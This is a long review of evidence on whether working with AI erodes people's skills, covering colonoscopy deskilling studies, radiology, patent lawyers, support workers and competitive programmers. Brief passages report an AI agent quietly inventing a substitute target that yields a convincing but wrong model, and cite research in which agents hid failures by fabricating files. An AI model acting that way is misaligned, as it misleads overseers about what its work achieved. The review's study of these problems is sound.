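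But real recruiters made many mistakes. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that they were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker program and 74.4% with the better one. Collins regards these as about the same, and notes that the clearer difference came from a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence. Dell'Acqua also described the two programs to recruiters in different words, which may have caused some of the difference. On these figures, the better program on its own would have been more accurate than every group of recruiters except those with the perfect program.

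### Does a lost skill matter if the AI stays?

Collins's point leads to the objection that if the AI is always available and better than the person, losing a skill does no harm, and people may even do better once they stop trying to correct the AI.

Shaw and Nave's results lend this some support. In their first experiment, people rejected about 20% of the AI's wrong answers but also about 7% of its right ones. Even if they replaced every wrong answer they rejected with a right one, their changes would raise accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. With pay and feedback, people rejected 42% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones, which lowers the threshold to about 16%. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time would be more accurate without their changes. People might learn to reject fewer answers from an AI that rarely erred, but they might then accept more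 of its mistakes.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps make the objection more precise. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. By this definition, a programmer who can't trace a fault but reliably gets the online shop they want is still in control of what matters to them. This view also fits Balepur and colleagues' agent users, who understood their programs less well than the chatbot users did but extended them about as well.

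People who find the objection convincing often point to calculators, but generative AI can take over more of the thinking. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses this difference to explain why students retained less knowledge with generative AI but not with calculators or search engines. This explanation is an interpretation of the data that the study didn't test, and it doesn't show that students would need the lost reasoning later.

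Whether people need the skill when the AI is unavailable depends mostly on whether the work can wait. The programmer who finished two features a week before using an agent finished six with it and, a year later, one and a half without it. If the agent is down for half a week each year, the lost skill reduces the year's output by a quarter of a feature, while the agent adds nearly 200. The customer support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study did better during outages than people who had never had the AI. The accountants who lost their fixed-asset software did much worse, because the firm had replaced it permanently and still had clients to serve. So outages are a good reason to maintain skills for urgent work, or when a tool might disappear permanently, but a fairly weak one for most programming.

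A stronger reason is that the AI sometimes fails without anyone noticing. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. They used GitHub Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions said so. When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it made up a substitute for leaving from other information about the employees, then predicted the substitute from the same information. This is like defining "likely to leave" as attending few meetings, then using meeting attendance to predict who is likely to leave. The model looks about 90% accurate or better, but it can't predict who will leave.

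Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 produced one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it. They were seven of the nine people with less expertise in data science and four of the six with more. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists. Expertise seems to help, but it doesn't protect someone who leaves the work to the agent. One expert handed the task to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Two participants asked the AI to check its own work, one by having agents criticize each other's work and the other by asking whether the result met all the requirements, but neither learned of the flaw.

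Participants then looked for planted flaws in another plan and another analysis, without AI. Seventy percent caught the decision to leave out people who hadn't adopted the tool under study, a mistake they could see from the text. Nobody caught a passage that explained what a negative correlation would mean when the correlations were close to zero, which they could notice only by comparing the explanation with the numbers.

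Ma and colleagues had no group working without the agent, so they can't show that delegation made people worse at finding flaws. They also gave participants half an hour for a task that job applicants had several days to do. But the study is good evidence that an agent can produce a convincing wrong result and that people often accept it. A stronger agent might avoid this flaw, but its remaining mistakes could be harder to find. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files.

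People may also need to be able to find errors because they are responsible for the result. Mitchell and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to interpret a system's output, watch for anomalies and override it. A designer in Ma and colleagues' study said they wouldn't let an agent do a vaguely defined task in one go if they had to present the result to leadership and "be responsible for it".

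Making people responsible for checking doesn't ensure that they catch errors. The recruiters earned more when they were accurate, but by Collins's figures they still did worse than the 85% program alone. If the person responsible is worse than the AI, requiring them to approve its work may give the firm someone to blame without reducing mistakes. A firm could instead rely on a few people who keep the skill, which would be cheaper than maintaining it in everyone, but those people would need time to check what the agents produce.

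Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor checking could also make the AI itself worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval of their output. If tired or unskilled overseers approve whatever sounds fluent, the training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries more than correct work. Mitchell and colleagues present no data of their own for this argument, and the problem matters less if developers also measure correctness in other ways. They suggest that employers plant known errors in agents' output to see whether overseers catch them. This would extend Oertel and colleagues' method to ordinary work, where errors may be rare and people don't know when to look for them.

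## Have doctors lost skill after working with AI?

Medicine has the best evidence on whether experienced people lose a skill after working with AI, and most of it comes from colonoscopy. The doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can slowly turn into cancer. Doctors miss about 22% to 26% of adenomas, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026).

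A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, so finding five in one patient counts the same as finding one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so hospitals use the rate as a measure of quality. The rate also depends on the patients, because older people and men have more adenomas.

The AI in these studies analyses the camera's picture during the examination and marks anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. The doctor still steers the camera, judges each mark and removes the growth. The AI helps the doctor see rather than doing the work as an agent would, but the studies are relevant because they test whether doctors lose a well-established skill. The AI seems to help while it is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of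 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it.

### Four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system for colonoscopy in November and December 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

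The centres were in a trial that randomly assigned each date as an AI or non-AI day. The equipment switched the AI on or off automatically, so doctors couldn't save it for difficult patients. Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. They compared 648 colonoscopies from non-AI days over about three months with 795 from the three months or so before anyone had AI.

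The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjusting for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) fell by 31%. The odds ratio was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

Choosing the dates at random makes the AI days and non-AI days of that winter comparable with each other. But the 28.4% comes from the previous autumn, so the comparison that matters for deskilling is not randomized, and anything else that changed between the two periods could have lowered the rate.

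Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when they used AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before they had it. An earlier randomized trial had found that this system raised detection by about a fifth, so with the same patients and equally careful doctors, the rate should have been around 34%. Either the doctors had become less careful even when using AI, or something else had lowered detection on days both with and without it.

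Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation for the results on non-AI days. They also suggest that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because earlier use of AI may have made doctors in the comparison groups worse. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

### What else changed that winter

The patients seen after the AI was introduced were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% of them were men, up from 38%. The age difference would lower detection and the sex difference would raise it, but both are too small to explain the fall. Doctors found adenomas in about 15% of patients under 60 and 36% of older ones. If 5% of all patients had shifted from the older group to the younger one, detection would have fallen by about one percentage point, compared with the actual fall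 of six.

Unrecorded differences between the groups are harder to rule out. The reason for the colonoscopy is unknown for 37% of the patients. Zhou also points out that the paper doesn't make clear whether every patient in the later group came from the random assignment of dates.

Another objection is that the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London raises it in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, noting that colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have replaced screening examinations with other ones instead of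 working twice as hard. But this also means that the patients reached the centres by a different route.

The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 of the 795 colonoscopies, which is surprisingly even for a count of every eligible patient over three months. If each centre supplied a sample of about 200, the total is weak evidence of how busy the doctors had been.

Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor examines the bowel while pulling the camera back. Those data would at least have shown whether the doctors had been looking for less time. If they had, they could have been hurrying because of a full waiting room, or they could have come to trust the AI and kept looking more briefly on days without it. Only the second would be an effect of AI, and withdrawal times alone might not distinguish the two.

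The other measures didn't fall significantly, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, the same relative fall as in the detection rate. This change only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half. Still, there is no sign that doctors were missing more of the most dangerous growths.

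Most of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, and with so few doctors, something particular to one or two people or one centre could have produced the difference. The size of the fall also varied by centre. The rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at one and only from 21.7% to 20.9% at another.

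Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may have contributed, because a centre with an unusually good autumn tends to have a more ordinary winter. That could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it doesn't explain the fall in the average well, since centres that had been unlucky in the autumn should have improved.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if the AI caused the whole fall, three months is a short time for skill atrophy. The doctors still did nearly half of their recorded colonoscopies without AI, so they were still practising. In the pooled studies of movement skills, people who didn't practise at all took about six and a half months to lose half of their accuracy gains. Osmani suggests that the doctors may simply have changed their habits in a way that hurt their performance when the AI was off. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors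 who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused without it.

Doctors' habits could also change for good reasons. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps give more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They regard this as harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. No one has measured whether the Polish doctors paid more attention to anything else, and if they did, it didn't make up for the adenomas they missed on non-AI days.

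In a reply printed after that letter, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and asked for rigorous trials with careful control groups. They agreed with other critics that evidence on less experienced doctors is scarce and that the loss might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, precancerous growths that look different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to spot. The study's detection rate did not include these lesions. They did not discuss the changes in patients and workload or the missing withdrawal times, although the original paper lists all of them as limitations.

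*Is AI ruining our skills?*, a *Nature* news report (Lenharo, 2026), is less cautious. It presents the study as showing how quickly AI can erode people's abilities, though it also quotes Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, as saying that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

Mori also worked on the next large study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

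Pedersen and colleagues counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The less experienced doctors found more with AI, and neither group changed significantly once it was gone. Of the six experienced doctors, three ended with a lower rate than they started with and three with a higher one.

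Pedersen and colleagues observed no deskilling, but they designed the study to detect an improvement of five percentage points, not to rule out a small loss. For the experienced doctors, the range of 0.76 to 1.12 corresponds to a final rate of about 23% to 31%. A fall of five points, nearly as large as the Polish one, is therefore possible, though a much smaller change is more likely.

### Do the two studies conflict?

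The Norwegian range for experienced doctors excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, but the two ranges overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. Comparing the estimates directly is a better check, and a rough calculation gives about a 7% chance of a gap at least this large if the true effects were the same. The studies probably differ, but the evidence for a real conflict is modest.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish rate counts adenomas of any size, confirmed in a laboratory, while the Norwegian one counts any polyp that the doctor estimated to be at least 5 mm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a colonoscopy trial in which most of the extra adenomas that AI helped doctors find were under 10 mm, and many were 5 mm or less. If doctors who get used to AI stop looking hard for the tiniest growths, the Polish rate would fall and the Norwegian one might barely change.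 This would also fit the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland, but it is only a guess, because neither study reports how detection of the smallest growths changed.

Pedersen and colleagues stress that the Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. On this view, relying on AI dulls a doctor's attention, but the effect wears off after the AI is gone. The third Norwegian phase lasted for months, so a doctor could have been worse for the first few weeks and recovered without the average showing it.

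The amount of AI use also fits this account. The experienced Norwegian doctors each did about 180 colonoscopies with AI. The Polish doctors averaged only about 39 in the data, though they did others that the analysis left out. If lost practice caused the Polish decline, the Norwegian doctors should have lost more skill. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked it. Doctors who paid little attention to the AI's marks had less reason to depend on them.

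### Three years of working both ways

A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the idea that part-time use of AI dulls attention. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that used AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023, so its doctors, like those in Poland, did some examinations with AI and others without it. Their detection rate without AI didn't fall over the three years. Doctors who had already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients got better at working without AI, and the rest didn't change significantly.

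The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). It had no group of doctors who never used AI, and Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three years anyway. Ordinary improvement could therefore hide a small loss of skill from using AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring, but notes that the study took place at a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI on its research team. The editorial also says the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, since all 19 doctors in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

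*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double. The letter's explanation is that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, which would be a harm from using AI rather than a loss of skill. But the researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics instead of assigning them to rooms at random, and invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps. The gap could therefore mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI. If so, the comparison between rooms is unreliable, although each doctor's trend over time may still be informative.

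### Doctors who are still learning

The risk for beginners is never-skilling, which means never learning the skill in the first place. The closest thing to a test of this is Pedersen and colleagues' data on seven less experienced doctors. Their rate without AI rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the odds ratio of 1.03 indicates almost no change. The two figures differ because three of the seven, who had relatively low rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The final average therefore depends mostly on the other four, who had done better from the start.

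An odds ratio close to 1 is also less reassuring for a beginner than for an expert. These doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which might have been expected to make them better. Their patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps easier to find, and the reported ratio doesn't adjust for them. So the doctors may have improved less than they should have, or even got slightly worse. But other studies that Pedersen and colleagues cite suggest that trainees' detection rates level off after a few hundred colonoscopies, in which case there was little improvement left to make. The study didn't include trainees who never had AI, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

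The kind of help may matter as well. Some systems that mark polyps also predict whether they are precancerous, a judgment that doctors also make by eye. Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), in *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, argue that doctors can learn from this prediction because it gives them immediate feedback. They report improvement at a Montreal centre between 2021 and 2025. Doctors who make their own judgment first can check it against the prediction, whereas a mark on the screen shows them where a polyp is before they have had a chance to find it. But the analysis used existing patient data and didn't assign doctors to use the AI or not, so they may have improved through ordinary practice.

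### Radiology, pathology and diagnosis

Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 for evidence on diagnostic AI, including how doctors perform without it after using it. The only direct evidence Sánchez found on that question was in the Polish study. The search missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies, so it could have missed others. Even so, no study in radiology or pathology seems to have measured doctors' unassisted performance before and after months of working with AI.

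The radiology experiments Sánchez describes test the effect of AI while doctors are using it. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced ones. In another, ten British breast-screening readers looked at the same examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They resemble the recruiters who put in less effort with a better program. Since the readers found many of these cancers when working alone, the experiment shows reliance on AI rather than a loss of skill.

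Chat assistants raise the same problem in diagnosis. A randomized trial gave 44 doctors access to a language model while they worked through written cases. Doctors whose model gave some deliberately wrong advice reasoned less accurately than those whose model gave unaltered advice, though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The trial didn't test how well they diagnosed without the model afterward.

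Breast screening now comes closer to delegation than colonoscopy does. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%. The women were no more likely to develop a cancer between screening rounds, so the trial gives no sign that the change harmed patients. But radiologists who read far fewer mammograms get far less practice, and they may already have seen the AI's assessment when they read the rest. Testing the radiologists without AI on a set of old mammograms, before the change and again a few years later, would show whether they had become worse at finding cancers.

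## What happens in other work after months or years with AI?

People who use AI at work for months have time to lose a skill, but also to learn from the tool. Most research on generative AI covers only minutes to weeks, as Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) point out in their review *When AI performs, what remains?* Three longer studies follow patent lawyers, customer support workers and competitive programmers.

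### Patent lawyers after three months

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave randomly selected patent lawyers an AI writing tool for three months, then tested everyone without it. A patent application contains claims, which set out what the patent protects. Lawyers need years of supervised practice to write claims well, because a single word can change how much the patent covers.

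The researchers invited 24 law firms that regularly do patent work for Google, according to Park (2026) in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed Korean summary of the paper. Eleven firms took part, with 133 lawyers. Within each firm, the researchers gave the AI to about two-thirds of the lawyers, balancing the groups by experience, so 90 lawyers had AI and 43 did not.

The tool was InFlow, an assistant rather than an agent, which Google had not released to the public. It could rewrite passages on request, add text that fitted the rest of the document, comment on drafts as an editor or expert might, and look for inconsistencies. Google updated it several times during the trial, and at one point switched its default chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the plan Autor registered beforehand, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), lawyers with the tool could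 also use it in their daily work.

After about 10 days, and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent from an inventor's notes and drawings. Only the AI group could use the tool. Attorneys from another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The AI group scored 0.34 standard deviations higher the first time and 0.38 higher the second. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior lawyers.

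At 90 days, everyone also worked without AI to correct a fictional patent draft full of mistakes and write five to ten comments on its strengths and weaknesses. The task imitates how patent lawyers check one another's work for words such as "must" or "essential", which can needlessly narrow a patent's protection.

Sixty-seven senior and 24 junior lawyers finished this task. Seniors who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of those who had used AI did better than the average senior without it. Juniors who had used AI did no better on average than other juniors, but more of them did very well or very badly. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter, puts the overall gain at 0.32, close to the 0.33 you get by averaging the gains of the two groups, weighted by size.

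There is no sign that three months with AI made these lawyers worse at reviewing on average. In *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor said AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already had the right mental models improved their underlying skills.

The seniors may have done well for other reasons. Park says that Autor and colleagues describe the task as close to the judgment that senior lawyers ordinarily exercise without AI, so it may suit seniors better than juniors. The faulty draft was also written by an AI, and the AI users had just had three months to practise correcting AI-written text. Everyone had four hours in total for the second drafting task and the review, so if the AI made drafting faster, its users had more time left for the review.

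The trial also didn't test how well the AI group could draft without AI, which was the skill they were most likely to lose. The unassisted task tested reviewing, which they may have done more of because they used AI. Reviewing may be the more important skill in the long run. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta say that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests. These lawyers have worked for companies that sell AI, but drafting tools have improved quickly enough to make the claim plausible.

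### Why the juniors' scores spread out

An unchanged average can hide large effects on individuals. Suppose juniors without AI score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. In a similar group, AI raises the scores of a random half by 10 points and lowers the rest by 10. That group also averages 50, but its standard deviation is about 14. The share scoring below 40 rises from 16% to about 26%, as does the share scoring above 60.

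According to Yao (2026) in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of competitive programmers, Autor and colleagues interpret their result roughly this way, with AI speeding up learning for some junior lawyers and replacing it for others. But the trial can't show which juniors AI helped, because each lawyer worked either with AI or without it, and nobody can know how the same person would have done in the other group.

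A wider spread in review quality matters to a law firm even if the average stays the same, because one bad review may let a fatal mistake through, while a brilliant review of a sound draft adds little. Lawyers also remain responsible for checking what they submit to the US patent office, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*.

However, the evidence on juniors comes from only 24 people who did the unassisted task, seven of whom had worked without AI. With so few people, the average effect on juniors could be anything from a loss of about 0.9 standard deviations to a gain of the same size, by a rough calculation. The wider spread is no more certain, because the standard deviation of seven people's scores can easily be half or one and a half times the true figure.

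The difference between seniors and juniors is uncertain for the same reason. The seniors' gain was 0.45, with a range from about zero to one. If AI had the same effect on both groups, chance would produce a difference at least this large about four times in ten. Adjusting for differences between firms and graders could make these estimates somewhat more precise, but testing whether juniors learn less from AI than seniors do would still require a larger trial.

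The registered plan was to have up to 350 lawyers correct sample drafts soon after they joined and again three months later. An earlier score for each lawyer would help show whether some juniors got worse or only improved less than the others. The plan also included comparing real patents from before and after the firms adopted the tool.

Dropouts probably didn't cause the result. Forty-two of the 133 lawyers didn't finish the unassisted task, but the dropout rates were similar, at 31% with AI and 33% without. Another reason for caution is that, according to Lichtenberg, Google ran and paid for the study and employs Autor's six co-authors. Google's role might make the favorable findings about the tool's drafts less convincing, though the graders didn't know who had used it. It seems less likely to explain the finding that juniors learned nothing on average.

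### Customer support during outages

In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, customer support workers used an AI that suggested replies during chats with customers. Riva and colleagues report that it raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled and least experienced workers gained 30%. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

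Yao reports that when the AI failed, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Riva and colleagues describe this as keeping part of the gain.

Ordinary experience can account for some of what they kept. Suppose a new worker solves 2 problems an hour before getting the AI, 2.6 with it and 2.3 during an outage a few months later. The worker seems to have kept half of the gain. But if a colleague who never had the AI went from 2 to 2.1 over the same months, the AI accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.3 improvement that remained, or a third of the original 0.6 gain. The comparison with workers who never had the AI, who also did worse during outages, is therefore more useful.

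The skill here is knowing what customers tend to ask and which answers work. The AI had learned from text by the company's best workers, so beginners who read its suggestions were in effect reading an experienced colleague's replies. This knowledge is fairly easy to pick up while using the tool, because each suggestion contains most of what the worker needs to know next time. The same problems also recur, and workers can tell from the customer's response within minutes whether an answer worked.

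By contrast, Yao cites a study in which AI route suggestions made low-skilled taxi drivers more productive without making them more skilled. A suggested route may come without an explanation, and the best route may be different an hour later, whereas a good answer about resetting a password is still good the next day.

Workers had seen the AI's suggestions recently, so the outages don't show whether workers would keep the knowledge if the firm removed the AI for six months. Speed is also an incomplete measure of skill, because workers can finish chats faster by giving stock answers that help less.

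The workers also took part in every conversation, so the outages are weak evidence of what new workers would learn in a firm where an AI agent answers routine questions on its own.

### Programmers who practise for contests

Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on short, difficult problems and compete in regular contests. The site automatically accepts or rejects each solution. Contest results determine a person's rating, which, like a chess rating, measures skill relative to other users.

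Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. About a quarter had also competed in the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three, or the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils. Contestants have to qualify for these finals, where they work in person under supervision and can't use AI. On Codeforces, anyone can practise with AI. The site banned it from rated contests in September 2024, but nobody enforces the ban.

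Yao doesn't know which users had AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI might leave in the practice records. Someone working by hand often submits a wrong solution, finds the mistake and tries again a few minutes later. Someone who pastes in a solution from an AI is more likely to get it right the first time, but if it fails, they may not know how to fix code they didn't write. Yao therefore combined three possible signs of AI use into a score: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer new attempts within 30 minutes of a failure.

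Newer users moved towards this pattern. Yao compared people who entered their first rated contest after GitHub Copilot's preview release in June 2021 with people who had done so by 2018. After ChatGPT came out, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose about six percentage points more in the newer group.

The timing of the change doesn't match the arrival of AI. Neither the newest users nor those who started between 2019 and June 2021 changed their habits suddenly when ChatGPT came out. At the same stage of their careers, the two groups were equally likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, even though the earlier one started before Copilot existed. The newest users also had no advantage over the oldest on the easiest problems, where AI would probably help most, and their largest advantage was on fairly difficult ones. Yao accepts that a gradual change in how people practise,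 combined with beginners becoming more experienced, could explain the shift just as well as AI does.

### Slower progress in the open pool

Among people who had not reached the ICPC or IOI finals, those whose practice looked more like AI use improved less. Yao compared each person's average rating before and after ChatGPT's release, adjusting for their earlier skill. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the measure of AI-like practice gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain of 300. Among people who had reached the finals, the difference was under 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

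The gap between the finalists and everyone else is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), but it varies with when people started. Among non-finalists, each extra point on Yao's score was associated with a loss of about 4 rating points for people who started by 2018, 11 for those who started between 2019 and June 2021, and 23 for those who started later. No group of finalists showed a clear loss. We would expect this pattern if learning with AI caused the losses, since people who learned to program before AI had already formed many of their skills.

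Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds banning AI screen out programmers who haven't learned to solve problems themselves. A programmer can use AI in place of practice, for example by submitting its solution without working through the problem. Or they can use it alongside practice, for example by asking for a hint after an hour of being stuck. The records of the two may look alike, but finalists would mostly be people who had used AI alongside practice, while the open pool would contain both groups.

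Yao sets this out in a simple model, *z* = L(*e*, *a*), where *z* is what a person can do without AI, *e* is the effort they put into practice and *a* is how much they use AI. L(0, *a*) = 0, so a person who makes no effort gains no skill however much AI they use. Yao assumes, but doesn't test, that more AI makes each hour of practice more valuable for someone who does make an effort. The contests reward those whose *z* exceeds a threshold, which gives people a reason to practise.

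People could end up on either side of the threshold for different reasons. Some may practise regardless of the tools they have, in which case the contests only separate them from people who don't. Others may practise only because they know they will have to perform without AI, in which case banning AI from a test would change how people learn. Yao's data fit both explanations, but only the second gives a school or employer reason to expect that such a test would improve anyone's skills.

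The finalists may also look unharmed for a less encouraging reason. If relying on AI makes everyone somewhat worse, a person who relied on it heavily and still qualified must have been unusually talented to begin with. The gap between heavy AI users and others would therefore be smaller among the finalists than in the whole population. This selection effect could hide much of the harm even if no one had learned well from AI.

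The result also depends on which people Yao counts as active. The comparison excluded about 43% of finalists and 34% of the others because they practiced too little after ChatGPT's release. When Yao made the activity rule as loose as possible, finalists with more AI-like habits also improved less, and the association was statistically significant. Yao therefore calls the contrast suggestive. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of unassisted skill, because people could use AI in the contests that determine them.

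### What happened at the finals

The ICPC finals are a cleaner test because contestants can't use AI there. Among contestants who started after Copilot appeared, those whose practice had become more AI-like since ChatGPT's release were on teams that solved more problems (p = 0.055). This association was stronger than for those who had started by 2018 (p = 0.028 for the difference). If AI-style practice damaged everyone's skill, it should have been associated with lower scores.

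This result is based on 80 contest appearances by 67 people in the newest group. The scores are also for teams of three, so a person with unusual habits may have benefited from two strong teammates.

These people may simply have been getting better. A programmer who improves quickly will solve more problems on the first attempt and do well at the finals, with or without AI. Yao tested a version of this explanation and found evidence against it. Before AI was available, higher-rated users had slightly less AI-like habits. As a person's rating rose, their habits also changed far too little to explain the shift among newer users. These results don't rule out other changes, though. For example, someone preparing for the finals might practise easier problems against the clock, which would also raise their share of first-attempt successes.

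### Task, experience and the kind of help

| | Patent lawyers | Customer support workers | Competitive programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Autor and colleagues | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Yao |
| What the AI did | Wrote, edited and criticized passages | Suggested replies | Unknown, use inferred from practice records |
| Test without AI | Correcting a faulty draft after about three months | Chats during outages | Team finals under supervision |
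| Who did better without AI | Seniors who had used AI; no average difference for juniors | Workers who had used AI | Among recent finalists, those whose practice had become more AI-like |
| How strong a test of AI's effect | Randomized, but with few juniors | Real work, but short interruptions | Many users, but no record of who used AI |

Beginners in both the law firms and the call centre gained most while they had the AI. Without it, junior lawyers showed no average gain, while support workers kept some of theirs. One likely reason is that a support worker can reuse a good reply almost unchanged. A well-written patent claim doesn't show which wordings the drafter rejected or why, so a junior may read it without learning how to judge the next one. A senior can notice that the AI chose a narrower word than they would have and think about which is better.

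Ma and colleagues saw a similar difference in their half-hour data analysis task. Experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often copied, delegated and reviewed its work superficially. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding also tended to finish less of the task. So a junior lawyer with a deadline may have good reason to work in the way that teaches them least.

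Experience alone may not be enough to preserve skills, however. After about three months of using AI, the very experienced Polish doctors found fewer adenomas without it than they had before. The trial with the Boston consultants suggested that doing more advanced work with AI doesn't necessarily build the skill behind it.

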